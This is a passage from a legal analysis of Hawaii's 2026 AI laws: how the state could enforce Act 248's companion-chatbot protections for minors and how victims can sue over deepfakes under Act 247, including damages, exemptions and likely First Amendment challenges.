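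The court counted every prescription that a pharmacy filled or refilled as a violation, because each came with the same deceptive label, and set the fine at $1,000 each. *FOF COL Order*, a later ruling in the case, recounts this reasoning. The same count would have produced a total of about $417 million at the statutory minimum or $8.3 billion at the maximum.

The Hawaii Supreme Court threw out that penalty in March 2023 because the companies had been unable to present a full defense on the deception claims, the Star-Advertiser reported. After a partial retrial, a second judge awarded $834 million for deception and $82 million for unfairness. The companies said they would appeal, according to Fortune (2024).

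If a court treated conversations like prescriptions, an operator that failed to show known minors the AI label could commit hundreds of thousands of violations in a few months. The operator would argue that a drug label accompanies a sale, while a chat session is only one use of a service. It could also ask for a fine near the minimum. The second Plavix judge found that the companies acted in bad faith, so an operator's good faith would probably help, even though the state doesn't have to prove intent.

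### Whether a family can still sue

Nothing in Act 248 creates a private right of action to enforce it, or supports "a private right of action under any other law". By contrast, other Hawaii laws that make a violation an unfair or deceptive practice let victims sue. The penalties section of the state's check-cashing law, for example, expressly gives "aggrieved consumers" the remedies in section 480-13(b) of the Hawaii Revised Statutes.

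Two paragraphs later, the Act preserves every duty and remedy under other laws. The two provisions are compatible if a family's claim doesn't depend on Act 248. Parents could still sue for negligence, which means injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care, or for product liability, which covers injuries from defective products. They would have to prove that the operator breached a duty of care it owed their child or sold a defective product, and that the breach or defect caused the harm.

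It is less clear whether the family could mention the Act at trial. Plaintiffs in negligence cases often cite a broken safety law as evidence of carelessness. The operator would object that this uses Act 248 to "support" a private suit. The family could answer that the bar covers only the right to sue, not the use of the Act as evidence. Even if the operator won that argument, the family could still prove the underlying facts without citing the Act. For example, an expert could testify that the app had no crisis protocol and that careful companies have one.

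The House draft was more explicit, providing that "no person, including a consumer" could bring a private action to enforce the section, and that this bar overrode both section 480-2 and the paragraph preserving other remedies. The final text lacks those words, so a consumer might argue that Act 248 creates no new right to sue but leaves the existing one in section 480-2 alone. That argument would probably fail if the claim depended on a breach of the Act, because of the Act's words about supporting an action under another law.

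A consumer has better options outside the Act. Someone who paid for an app because of a false claim about its safety could sue under the general ban on deceptive practices, or for fraud. But this would rarely help a family whose child was hurt, because a federal court has held that sections 480-2 and 480-13 don't provide a claim for personal injury. The family would need to sue on another basis, such as negligence or product liability.

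A current lawsuit shows how a family can proceed on other grounds. In October 2026, a Hawaii mother sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT collected sensitive information from her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son without parental consent. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the girl had shared selfies because she was worried about acne. The mother alleges that ChatGPT's memory, follow-up questions and mirroring of users encourage children to reveal more. Those features resemble the ones that define an AI companion under Act 248, but Maxwell's account doesn't mention the Act. The mother wants to represent all US users who were minors when they accepted ChatGPT's terms and provided data from November 2022 onward.

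### An enforcement law without an enforcement budget

The Act appropriates no money for enforcement, although the Office of Consumer Protection had asked two House committees for $450,000 to hire three people. One would have been a technologist to help the office collect evidence and ask companies the right questions.

The state can still bring simple cases cheaply. An investigator could open an account with a 14-year-old's birth date, check for the AI label, look for the parental tools and say goodbye to see how the companion replies. A missing annual report would be even easier to prove. But to judge whether a company has met the duties that require "reasonable measures", the office has to interpret test results, training choices and internal logs, which it will struggle to do without technical help.

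Hawaii can also hire outside lawyers. Private counsel litigated the Plavix suit for the state, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the suit was still the state's own action. Hiring outside lawyers is more likely to work against a rich company than against a small app company that can't pay a large fine.

Money from other technology cases might help pay for enforcement. Hawaii will receive up to $76 million from a settlement between Meta and the states over children's safety, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi to receive up to $76 million in landmark multi-state settlement* (2026). The maximum is nearly 170 times what the office requested, but Act 248 doesn't direct any of the money to enforcement.

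### What New Mexico's case against Meta shows

The legislature's findings for Act 248 cite New Mexico's suit against Meta, which had two phases. The first ended in a $375 million penalty after jurors found that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

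The second phase came after Hawaii passed its bill. On August 6, 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million. He also ordered the company to reduce addictive features, improve its age checks and limit how its chatbots interact with children, the Associated Press reported. The judge set aside $420 million for treatment services for young people.

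The ordered changes may matter more than the $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, complained that the state's 1970 consumer protection law wasn't written with companies of this size in mind. Hawaii's penalty range is also decades old. Meta said it would appeal, and it can ask to delay payment until the appeal is over.

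Penalties in other cases can be far larger. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

States can also win payments and safety measures by settling with a company together. The Meta settlement that will bring Hawaii $76 million ended a trial in August and resolved claims by nearly every state. It was worth $17.1 billion overall (Ordonio, 2026, *Hawaiʻi to receive $76M from Meta settlement*) and requires Meta to add safety measures for children.

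### The state suits against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. Hawaii was not among them. The states allege that OpenAI broke their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

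The states filed separately to get the cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan's column *A view from DC* for the privacy association IAPP. They are asking for civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt OpenAI's testing of advanced AI until it meets specific safety conditions.

Arizona's complaint against OpenAI suggests what Hawaii could allege under section 480-2 without relying on Act 248. Arizona accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety and of hiding features that make users dependent, such as ChatGPT's humanlike manner and flattery. It also alleges that the product is unfair because OpenAI designed it to be addictive, without adequate testing or age checks. Two other counts concern unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice, and security failures.

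None of these claims requires Arizona to prove that ChatGPT is an AI companion. This could matter in Hawaii, where ChatGPT may fall outside Act 248's definition. The claims about dependency also address a subject that the conference committee removed from the bill. But the state would have to prove deception or unfairness from scratch.

Arkansas also alleges negligence, defective design and violations of its privacy law for minors. Iowa emphasizes harm to older residents, which can increase penalties in that state.

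OpenAI disputes the allegations. It points to ChatGPT for Teens, which it released in August with parental controls and break reminders, and says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The suits show how states are framing such cases, but it is too early to tell whether courts will accept the arguments.

### Enforcement so far

Hawaii does not appear to have taken any public enforcement action under Act 248 by early December 2026. That is not surprising for a law less than five months old, and the state could be investigating a company without having announced it. The Plavix suit took more than six years to reach its first judgment.

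In November, Attorney General Anne Lopez also led a group of 45 state attorneys general urging Congress to pass the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi Attorney General Lopez backs federal legislation for keiki online safety measures* (2026).

Character.AI, whose chatbot prompted Hawaii's bill, would once have been an obvious first target, but it is now bankrupt, so a fine might go largely unpaid. The 40 attorneys general who filed a notice in the bankruptcy case are also concerned about whoever buys the business. The Illinois Attorney General warned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary restrictions on minors' access. If a buyer reopened the service to teenagers in Hawaii, Act 248 would require it to protect those it knew to be minors, but not to keep them out.

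## Suing over an unauthorized deepfake under House Bill 2137

Act 248 bars private suits, but Act 247 relies on them. It lets people sue whoever publishes a deepfake of them. Under the text that the Hawaii State Legislature enacted, the victim has to prove four things:

1. The content is a realistic digital imitation of an identifiable person.
2. The defendant knowingly published it.
3. The person did not consent in writing.
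4. The imitation appeared in connection with an advertisement, caused harm, or served to commit fraud, defamation, harassment or another crime.

The defendant still wins if the content falls under an exemption, such as the one for satire.

Only the person imitated, or their estate, can claim damages. Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice, phones his grandmother and persuades her to wire $9,000. She can't sue under the Act because the scammer imitated her grandson. He probably can't either, because "publish" means releasing something to the public, and the scammer called only one person. The Act's findings mention fraud, but its remedies don't cover this form of it.

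### Whether the clip is realistic and made with AI

The imitation must be AI-generated, so a human impersonator's performance doesn't count, and neither does a clip faked with ordinary editing software. The version that the House passed also covered "computer-synthesized" content, but a Senate committee deleted that phrase. A victim may have to prove, without seeing the publisher's computer, that AI made the clip.

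"Realistic" means so lifelike that a reasonable person would believe the clip is authentic. The legislature found that detection rates for deepfakes are as low as 62%, "even among experts." It cited no study, so it is unclear what the experts watched or heard. If half of the clips were fake, guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The judges of spoken dialogues in *Human or Machine?* did somewhat better, but they weren't listening for a copy of someone's voice.

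A reasonable person isn't an expert, so a clip that most experts would recognize as fake can still be realistic. A victim could show the clip to a sample of ordinary people and tell the court how many thought it was real.

If a publisher captions a deepfake "made with AI", a reasonable viewer may no longer believe it, and the publisher can argue that it isn't realistic. That argument would leave a serious gap for sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake. The victim's best answer is that the definition is about whether the "depiction, audio, or video" is believable, and a caption isn't part of the video. Earlier drafts of the bill support this reading because they required an AI label on realistic digital imitations, which makes sense only if a labeled imitation can still be realistic.

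### Still images and altered footage

The Act doesn't clearly cover photos, although Hawaii Public Radio reported that people falsely portrayed "in photos or videos" can sue. To count as a digital imitation, the content must portray the person "in a sound recording or audiovisual work". Federal copyright law defines an audiovisual work as a series of related images, so a single photo would not meet that definition.

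A victim could reply that the definition lists "depiction" separately from audio and video, so the word must add something, and that the findings mention non-consensual pornography, much of which consists of photos. But the history of the wording counts against this argument, because the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, proposed the phrase about sound recordings and audiovisual works in April. Its letter is in the same file as *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026).

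A month earlier, the association had sent legislators the text of the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas, in a joint letter filed with Chaine's *Testimony in SUPPORT of HB2137 HD2, Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The federal bill covers replicas in a "sound recording, image, audiovisual work" or transmission. Hawaii's definition leaves out "image", so a court would probably conclude that a still photo doesn't qualify unless the publisher puts it in a video or perhaps a slideshow.

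The definition also requires a work in which the person "did not actually perform or appear." If someone used AI to change a guest's words in a real television interview, the publisher could argue that the guest did appear in it. The NO FAKES bill expressly covers real recordings that someone has materially altered, but Hawaii's Act has no such clause.

This argument is weaker than the one about photos. The Act's exemptions refer to content "generated or altered" by AI, which would be odd if the Act never covered altered footage. A court could also treat the altered interview as a new work in which the guest never spoke those words.

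### Publication and consent

The January bill prohibited creating, publishing, or distributing a harmful deepfake. In February testimony, the attorney general's office advised dropping "create" and "distribute" after a federal judge blocked the state's election deepfake law (Hawaii Department of the Attorney General). The House consumer protection committee agreed (Hawaii State Legislature, *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 689-26*, 2026). The Act therefore doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it, threatens to post it, or sends it to one friend. It is unclear whether a group chat with 200 students counts as "the public."

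A publisher can be liable without knowing that the victim refused consent. A Senate draft in March had required that knowledge, as the trade groups CCIA and TechNet had proposed. The Hawaii State Commission on the Status of Women called the requirement a loophole, and the next two committees removed it, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3740* (2026). An advertiser that publishes a deepfake of a singer is liable even if its agency falsely assured it that the singer had agreed.

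The word "knowingly" probably still protects people who repost a deepfake because they think it is real. They know they are publishing a video, but not that it is an imitation.

Consent must be express, written, and given by the person or an authorized representative. The Act doesn't require the document to mention AI or any particular use, so a broad release that an actor signed years ago might count. The NO FAKES bill, by contrast, would require a license to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

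If the imitation appears in connection with an advertisement, the victim doesn't have to prove harm. Otherwise, harm is usually the easiest remaining ground to prove, because emotional distress alone is enough. The January bill required only that harm be "likely". The attorney general's office objected that publishers would have to guess what was likely and might censor themselves.

### A satirical video of a mayor

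The Act exempts parody, satire, commentary, criticism, scholarship, and political or educational expression. Suppose a comedian posts a lifelike AI video in which a mayor announces a tax on surfboards. The mayor would lose a lawsuit over the video, even though he didn't consent to it and is embarrassed by it. The comedian doesn't have to label the video, and the exemption applies even if some viewers believe it.

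The version that the House passed exempted satire and political expression only if the publisher did not intend to deceive a reasonable person. The Senate removed that condition. As a result, if a rival's campaign posts a fake, non-satirical video of the mayor taking a bribe, the campaign can argue that the video is exempt as political expression.

The mayor would answer that the Act expressly covers imitations used to commit defamation, and that exempting every political lie would deny politicians almost all of that protection. It is hard to predict who would win. The mayor may do better with an ordinary defamation suit. Public officials must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but someone who fabricates a video of a bribe knows it is false.

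There are also exemptions for:

- AI content that illustrates a news story
- portrayals of a person as themselves in documentaries or in historical or biographical works, "including some degree of fictionalization"
- advertisements for any exempt work, if the imitation is relevant to the work's subject

The last two, which the film studios proposed, don't cover a film that puts a living actor's cloned face on an invented character, since the film doesn't portray the actor as himself. He could sue if he can show harm, such as a lost fee.

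The legislature dropped an exemption for any other use that the First Amendment protects. The attorney general's office had warned that the exemption might cancel most of the labeling rule then in the bill. Publishers can still raise the First Amendment in court, whether or not the Act mentions it.

### Broadcasters and online platforms

The Act doesn't apply to a medium that carries other people's content. It lists newspapers, magazines, television, streaming services, cable systems and transit advertisements as examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so the exemption probably covers social media too. A television station that airs a dealer's deepfake commercial is protected, but the dealer is not. If the station's own marketing staff made the deepfake, the station is liable like anyone else.

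Section 230 of title 47 of the United States Code also protects online platforms, generally shielding them from liability for content that someone else provided. Act 247 neither limits nor expands that protection.

Together, these protections let a platform ignore a victim's complaint without violating the Act. CCIA and TechNet, two of the platforms' own trade groups, had suggested a tougher rule in their March letter, published with testimony from the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General. Their proposal would have protected a platform that promptly removed a deepfake after a court order or a sufficiently detailed notice from the victim. A platform that ignored the notice could have been liable.

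A platform is in a weaker position if its own AI tool makes the deepfake and posts it publicly, for example in reply to a user's request. The platform would argue that the user provided the content by requesting it, while the victim would argue that the platform's software created it, so it isn't third-party content under either law. If the tool shows the deepfake only to the user who requested it, the platform probably hasn't published it.

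### What "$25,000 per advertisement" means

A successful plaintiff can get money, reasonable attorneys' fees, and an order to remove the deepfake or stop distributing it. If the plaintiff proves malice, the court can add punitive damages.

The Act allows up to $25,000 "per advertisement" or actual damages. It defines an advertisement as a message whose primary purpose is to promote a product, service or commercial transaction. If the deepfake isn't in an advertisement, the victim can recover only actual damages, which means proving a loss or injury and what it is worth. The Act sets no cap on actual damages, although press reports make $25,000 sound like the maximum. The Hawaii Office of the Governor also misdescribed the damages as up to $25,000 "per piece of content," which Hawaii Public Radio and Maui News' *Gov. Green signs bills targeting ‘deepfakes’* (2026) repeated.

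The House had approved up to $50,000 "per violation" in addition to actual damages. CCIA and TechNet proposed the new wording in March, and the Senate labor committee adopted it. The committee may not have noticed how much this changed the bill. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3355* (2026) describes the amendment as lowering the cap "from $50,000 per advertisement to $25,000 per advertisement", although the House text was not limited to advertisements. That description might explain the press reports, but a court would almost certainly follow the Act's wording.

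### A singer's cloned voice in three versions

Suppose a car dealer clones a Honolulu singer's voice for a commercial and runs it in 15-, 30- and 60-second versions. She would have charged $40,000, and the commercial earned the dealer $60,000 in profit.

The Act doesn't specify whether three versions of a commercial are one advertisement or three. It defines an advertisement as a "message", so the dealer will argue that all three versions carry the same message, and she will argue that he published three separate recordings. The dealer probably has the better argument if the versions differ only in length, but versions that promote different cars look more like separate messages.

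She can also use Hawaii's publicity rights law. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Infringement of right; use without consent; profit or not for profit* (2009) makes it an infringement to use someone's name, voice, signature or likeness to advertise goods without their consent. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Infringement of right; circuit courts; injunctions; liability for damages and profits; impoundment* makes the infringer liable for $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the infringement that the damages don't already include.

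| Basis for the award | If one advertisement | If three advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Act 247, amount per advertisement | Up to $25,000 | Up to $75,000 |
| Act 247, actual damages | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Publicity rights law | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In this example, the award would be higher under the older publicity rights law. Act 247 is more useful to a singer who can't prove a lost fee or the dealer's profits. She might then get up to $75,000 under Act 247, compared with $10,000 under the publicity rights law, which counts a use of someone's voice as one infringement however many copies there are. But a court could award much less than $75,000, while the $10,000 is a minimum.

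The two laws also treat attorneys' fees differently. Under the publicity rights law, whoever wins may recover them, so a singer who loses might have to pay the dealer's lawyers. Act 247 lists fees only as a remedy for the person imitated. The singer can sue under both laws, since each preserves other remedies, but a court wouldn't compensate her twice for the same loss.

### A sexual deepfake posted by a classmate

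Suppose a boy uses AI to make a realistic sexual video of a 15-year-old classmate and posts it on a public account. Her parents can sue on her behalf because the video is a digital imitation, he published it knowingly, and it caused her emotional distress. Because the video isn't an advertisement, she has to prove actual damages, for example through therapy bills and testimony about missed school. A teenage defendant rarely has money, but Hawaii law generally makes parents liable for wrongs their minor children commit.

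If he posted a fake nude photo instead, she probably has no claim under Act 247. This gap is probably the Act's worst, because a photo can be as damaging as a video and is at least as easy to make.

Two criminal laws do cover photos. In 2021, Hawaii added sexual deepfakes to its crime of violation of privacy in the first degree. The law applies to anyone who intentionally creates, discloses or threatens to disclose such an image or video, according to the wording quoted in MultiState's *Hawaii* (2024). Act 247 doesn't cover threats. The offense is a class C felony, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *SB309 CD1* (2021), and the offender must have intended to harm the person depicted or acted out of revenge. Imua Alliance, which works with survivors of image-based sexual abuse, told legislators that perpetrators increasingly make or threaten to make synthetic sexual images to extort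 or control their victims.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires social media platforms and similar services to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. A request under this law will usually be the girl's fastest way to get the video removed, since a Hawaii court order would bind the boy but not necessarily the platform.

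| Law | What it covers | Still images | What the victim can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 247 | AI imitations in advertisements, or that cause harm or serve certain wrongs | Probably not | Court order, damages, legal fees |
| Publicity rights law | Use of a person's identity in goods, advertising or fundraising | Yes | Court order, at least $10,000, profits |
| State privacy crime | Sexual deepfakes that someone makes, shares or threatens to share to cause harm or take revenge | Yes | Prosecution of the offender |
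| Take It Down Act | Intimate images and sexual deepfakes that someone publishes without consent | Yes | Removal within 48 hours, prosecution |

Act 247 adds the most for victims of deepfakes that are neither sexual nor commercial, such as a fake recording of a teacher shouting a racial slur. The other three laws don't cover that recording, so without Act 247 the teacher would have to rely on defamation or another general claim. Act 247 also gives the 15-year-old a way to seek money without waiting for a prosecutor or proving that the boy meant to hurt her.

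### Filing deadlines and estates

Act 247 sets no filing deadline and refers to chapter 657 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes. That chapter allows two years to sue for libel or for injuries to persons or property, and six years for personal actions that no other law covers. A publisher would argue that the two-year limit applies, so filing within two years of publication is safer. For a minor, the filing period generally doesn't start until she turns 18.

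The Act took effect on July 14, 2026, and doesn't clearly cover deepfakes posted before then. But "publish" includes displaying something to the public, so a victim could argue that a publisher who keeps an old video online is still publishing it.

An estate can sue for up to ten years after the person's death, but this doesn't extend the filing deadline. Suppose a singer dies on January 1, 2030, and the two-year deadline applies. If an advertiser clones her voice in March 2032, her estate has until March 2034 to sue. If the advertiser clones it in June 2039, the estate has only until January 2040, when the ten years end.

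After that, a singer's estate can still use the publicity rights law if an advertisement includes the singer's voice. That law protects individuals for 70 years after death, under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Right is exclusive for individuals and personalities* (2020). The right in Act 247 is shorter but covers more kinds of imitation. Outside advertising, though, an estate may struggle to prove harm, because a dead person can't suffer emotional distress.

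### Anonymous and out-of-state publishers

The Act has no special procedure for finding an anonymous publisher. A victim can usually sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over account records. This costs money before the victim knows whether there is anyone worth suing, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address.

A Hawaii court can hear a suit against a publisher who lives in another state only if the publisher has a sufficient connection to Hawaii. A Nevada dealer who aims a deepfake commercial at Honolulu viewers has one, but someone who just posts a video that people in Hawaii can watch may not. Without that connection, the victim might have to sue in the publisher's home state and ask its court to apply Hawaii law. If the publisher is a scammer overseas, a victim who wins may still not collect any money or get the deepfake removed.

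The attorney general can also sue when a deepfake involves "broad public interest or widespread harm", such as a fake video of the governor announcing a tsunami evacuation. The state has more resources than most victims to trace a publisher, but it faces the same limits outside Hawaii. Under the Act, it can seek only an injunction or similar order, so it can't collect damages for the victims or fine the publisher.

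### What the bill lost on the way

| | January bill | Act 247 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a deepfake without publishing it | Covered | Not covered |
| Harm | Likely harm was enough | The imitation must cause harm |
| False endorsement | Unlawful in itself | Unlawful only in connection with an advertisement, or with harm or another listed wrong |
| Money | Up to $50,000 per violation, plus actual damages | Up to $25,000 per advertisement, or actual damages |
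| AI label on realistic imitations | Required for public distribution | Not required |
| Disclosure of synthetic performers | Required in most visual advertisements | Not required |

A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that looks human but doesn't resemble anyone in particular. The January bill required advertisers to disclose any synthetic performers they knew were in an advertisement, with fines of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The local branch of the performers' union, which represents more than 1,400 people in Hawaii, told legislators that viewers deserve to know whether the person on the screen is real (SAG-AFTRA's *HB 2137 Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The union was also trying to protect its members' work, since advertisers who use synthetic performers don't need to hire actors.

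The Senate narrowed the duty to deceptive uses, such as an invented customer who describes her experience with a product or an invented doctor with a medical license. The conference committee then deleted both the duty and the label for deepfakes, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 65-26* (2026). The committee gave no reasons.

The Chamber of Progress wanted the legislature to drop House Bill 2137 and amend the publicity rights law instead. Two other bills, House Bill 2607 and Senate Bill 2076, would have done this by adding deepfakes or digital replicas to that law's definition of "likeness", but BillTrack50 lists no action on either after February 6. Amending that law would have let the singer recover at least $10,000, but it would not have helped the teacher in the fake recording, because the law covers only uses in goods, advertising and fundraising.

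Nobody can sue under Act 247 over an AI-generated person who doesn't imitate anyone real, such as an invented doctor in a supplement advertisement who claims that the pills cured her patients. The state or a misled customer would have to rely on the general ban on deceptive practices in section 480-2.

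## Judging whether the two laws can survive challenge

On January 30, 2026, while legislators were considering both bills, a federal judge in Honolulu permanently blocked Hawaii's previous deepfake law. Her ruling is the best guide to how a court would treat Act 247, and part of it also affects the notices in Act 248.

### Why the election deepfake law failed

Act 191, passed in 2024, applied from February of each election year until the general election. It covered realistic digital fakes that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure. Distributing one was a crime for anyone who recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted. Candidates, the people depicted and some voter groups could also sue. A disclaimer was a defense, but in a video it had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other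 text.

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on social media, challenged the law before anyone had enforced it against them. O'Brien wanted to post an AI image of Governor Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

In *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Act 191 singled out speech by its subject and treated broadcasters better than other speakers. She therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that the state hadn't shown that fact-checking, voter education or existing laws would be inadequate. The state's lawyers also conceded that much of what the act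 restricted was already defamation.

Park also found the law too broad and too vague. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which could include a minor edit to a photo, and it applied even to a private message that only one person saw. Speakers had to guess how much risk of harm would break the law, and officials could use that vagueness to punish views they disliked.

### How far Act 247 answers the ruling

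| Problem with Act 191 | Act 247's answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| It covered satire and political speech | It exempts both | Disputes over what counts as satire or political expression |
| A risk of harm was enough | Outside advertising and listed wrongs such as fraud, the imitation must cause harm | Emotional distress counts as harm |
| It covered any digital technology, and private messages | It covers only AI imitations released to the public | Large group chats |
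| Speakers needed a disclaimer to avoid liability | It requires no label | Nothing |
| It favored broadcasters | It exempts any medium that carries other people's content | A court may again object to treating speakers differently |

The harm requirement is an improvement, but Act 247 still differs from defamation law because the victim doesn't have to prove that the video conveys anything false about what he did. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant in an unrecorded conversation that he won't rent to families with children, and she publishes a lifelike AI video that accurately re-creates the remark. He would lose a defamation suit because he said it, but the video has harmed his reputation and he never consented to it. She would rely on the exemption for commentary and criticism. If a court rejected that, she would still have a strong First Amendment defense.

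Act 247's findings describe gaps in federal law but don't explain why Hawaii's own defamation and publicity rights laws are inadequate, so the state would have to explain that in court. A challenger could point out that the legislature had two bills before it that would have added deepfakes to the publicity rights law instead.

The attorney general's power to seek an injunction is the weakest part of Act 247. An individual can sue only over a deepfake published in violation of the Act, but the attorney general's clause omits that limit and refers only to "broad public interest or widespread harm". Read literally, the clause would let her try to stop a popular deepfake that hurt nobody. A court would probably read the limit into the clause, though Park's concern about officials choosing their targets would still apply.

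### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Act 248 also raises the question of whether an AI companion's replies are protected speech, since no person writes them. If they aren't, most free speech challenges to the Act's limits on those replies fail.

The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother brought in federal court in Florida. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' replies, which it compared to those of video game characters, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Legal Newsline reported that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" because the company hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

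Conway left the question open because she was only deciding whether to dismiss the case at an early stage. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to MTSU. The family's settlement ended the case in January 2026, and a Florida trial court's ruling wouldn't bind a court in Hawaii.

Some free speech advocates think Conway was wrong. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that AI is now an integral tool for communicating and finding information. The best argument for protection is probably that users have a right to receive a reply, because a court can protect that right without deciding whether a language model is a speaker.

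The Act's definition of an AI companion may also help operators challenge it. If the state points to the persona and instructions a developer wrote as evidence that a product is a companion, the developer could use the same evidence to argue that the product's replies are the developer's own creative expression.

### Notices and reports

A court would probably uphold the duty to identify a companion as AI, because it requires a business to state an undisputed fact. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes a lenient test under which the government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its product if the requirement serves a sufficient interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

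Companies have had more success against health warnings. In 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required warnings for young users. NetChoice (2026) cited that ruling, then on appeal, in challenging a similar Minnesota law. In November, NetChoice sued New York over what *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) called state-scripted warnings that discourage people from using websites. The most relevant case for Hawaii is a challenge to California's social media warning law (Bilyk, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, 2026), because the same federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, covers both states.

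Hawaii's AI label is easier to defend than those warnings because it doesn't claim that the product is harmful, and operators can choose the wording. The hourly message to minors is harder to defend, since advice to take a break isn't a fact, but operators can avoid it by using the label.

An operator's best argument against the label comes from *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that Park quoted. Under that decision, even a pure transparency rule must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. The operator would argue that a companion's conversation is more like fiction than advertising, and that a label spoils it as a disclaimer spoils a joke. The state would answer that the label describes a product the company sells.

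*X Corp.* is a bigger threat to the annual reporting requirement. The court found that X was likely to succeed in challenging a California rule that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Hawaii asks for information that is less controversial and doesn't require operators to publish it. But an operator that describes its protocols against responses "promoting" suicide has to tell the state what it counts as promoting suicide.

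### Limits on design and output

The rule on unpredictable rewards is fairly safe because it governs when an app hands out points, not what the companion tells the user. According to the Congressional Research Service, some courts have found that limits on design features don't restrict speech. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit let California enforce most of a law on addictive feeds for minors but blocked a rule about hiding like counts. The Sixth Circuit, which doesn't cover Hawaii, ruled for Ohio in June 2026 in a case about minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories* sharply criticizes that decision as moral panic.

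The ban on discouraging minors from leaving is much more vulnerable to challenge. It lets a companion urge a teenager to log off but not to stay, so a court that treats the replies as speech may conclude that the Act favors one viewpoint. The ban also lacks a "reasonable measures" standard and an exception for emergencies. Under strict scrutiny, the state would need good evidence that pleas to stay harm minors, but De Freitas and his co-authors tested adults who had just started using the companion. The state's best argument is that the rule targets a manipulative design, much like a rule against hiding the button that cancels a subscription.

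The rule on violence may restrict protected speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the First Amendment protects advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Act 248 isn't limited to imminent violence, so it could cover a companion that encourages vague talk of revenge. The state would stress that the act requires only reasonable measures.

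The limits on sexual content are the easiest output limits to defend, because courts give states more room to keep sexual material from children. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on adult websites. However, that law used the legal test for material that is obscene for minors, which exempts works of serious value. Act 248's definition of sexually explicit conduct has no such exception, so an operator could argue that it covers a simulated sex scene in a serious film.

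States can also ban false advertising, and that power protects most uses of the rule against claiming to provide professional mental health care. It does not protect using the rule against a true claim, such as one the maker of a well-tested therapy chatbot might make.

### Vague terms

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech, but they don't demand perfect clarity.

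The "reasonable certainty" standard would probably survive a challenge. Courts already use the phrase, and it concerns a fact about the user, whereas Act 191 made people predict how voters would react. The law is also easier to defend because the standard doesn't require companies to investigate, a feature Mick Tobin criticized as a loophole. Without that requirement, companies are less likely to feel they have to check everyone's age, which could burden adults' access to speech.

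The phrase "evidence-based methods" is more vulnerable to challenge because the Act doesn't specify whom to measure, when or how, and a year-long violation could cost millions of dollars. The state's best argument is that measuring risk is conduct, so the stricter test for speech doesn't apply. A company that had measured nothing would have a weak case, because it would violate the Act under any reading.

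The conference committee had already reduced the risk of a vagueness challenge by deleting the limits that depended on "emotional dependency" and "romantic relationship".

### Section 230 and interstate commerce

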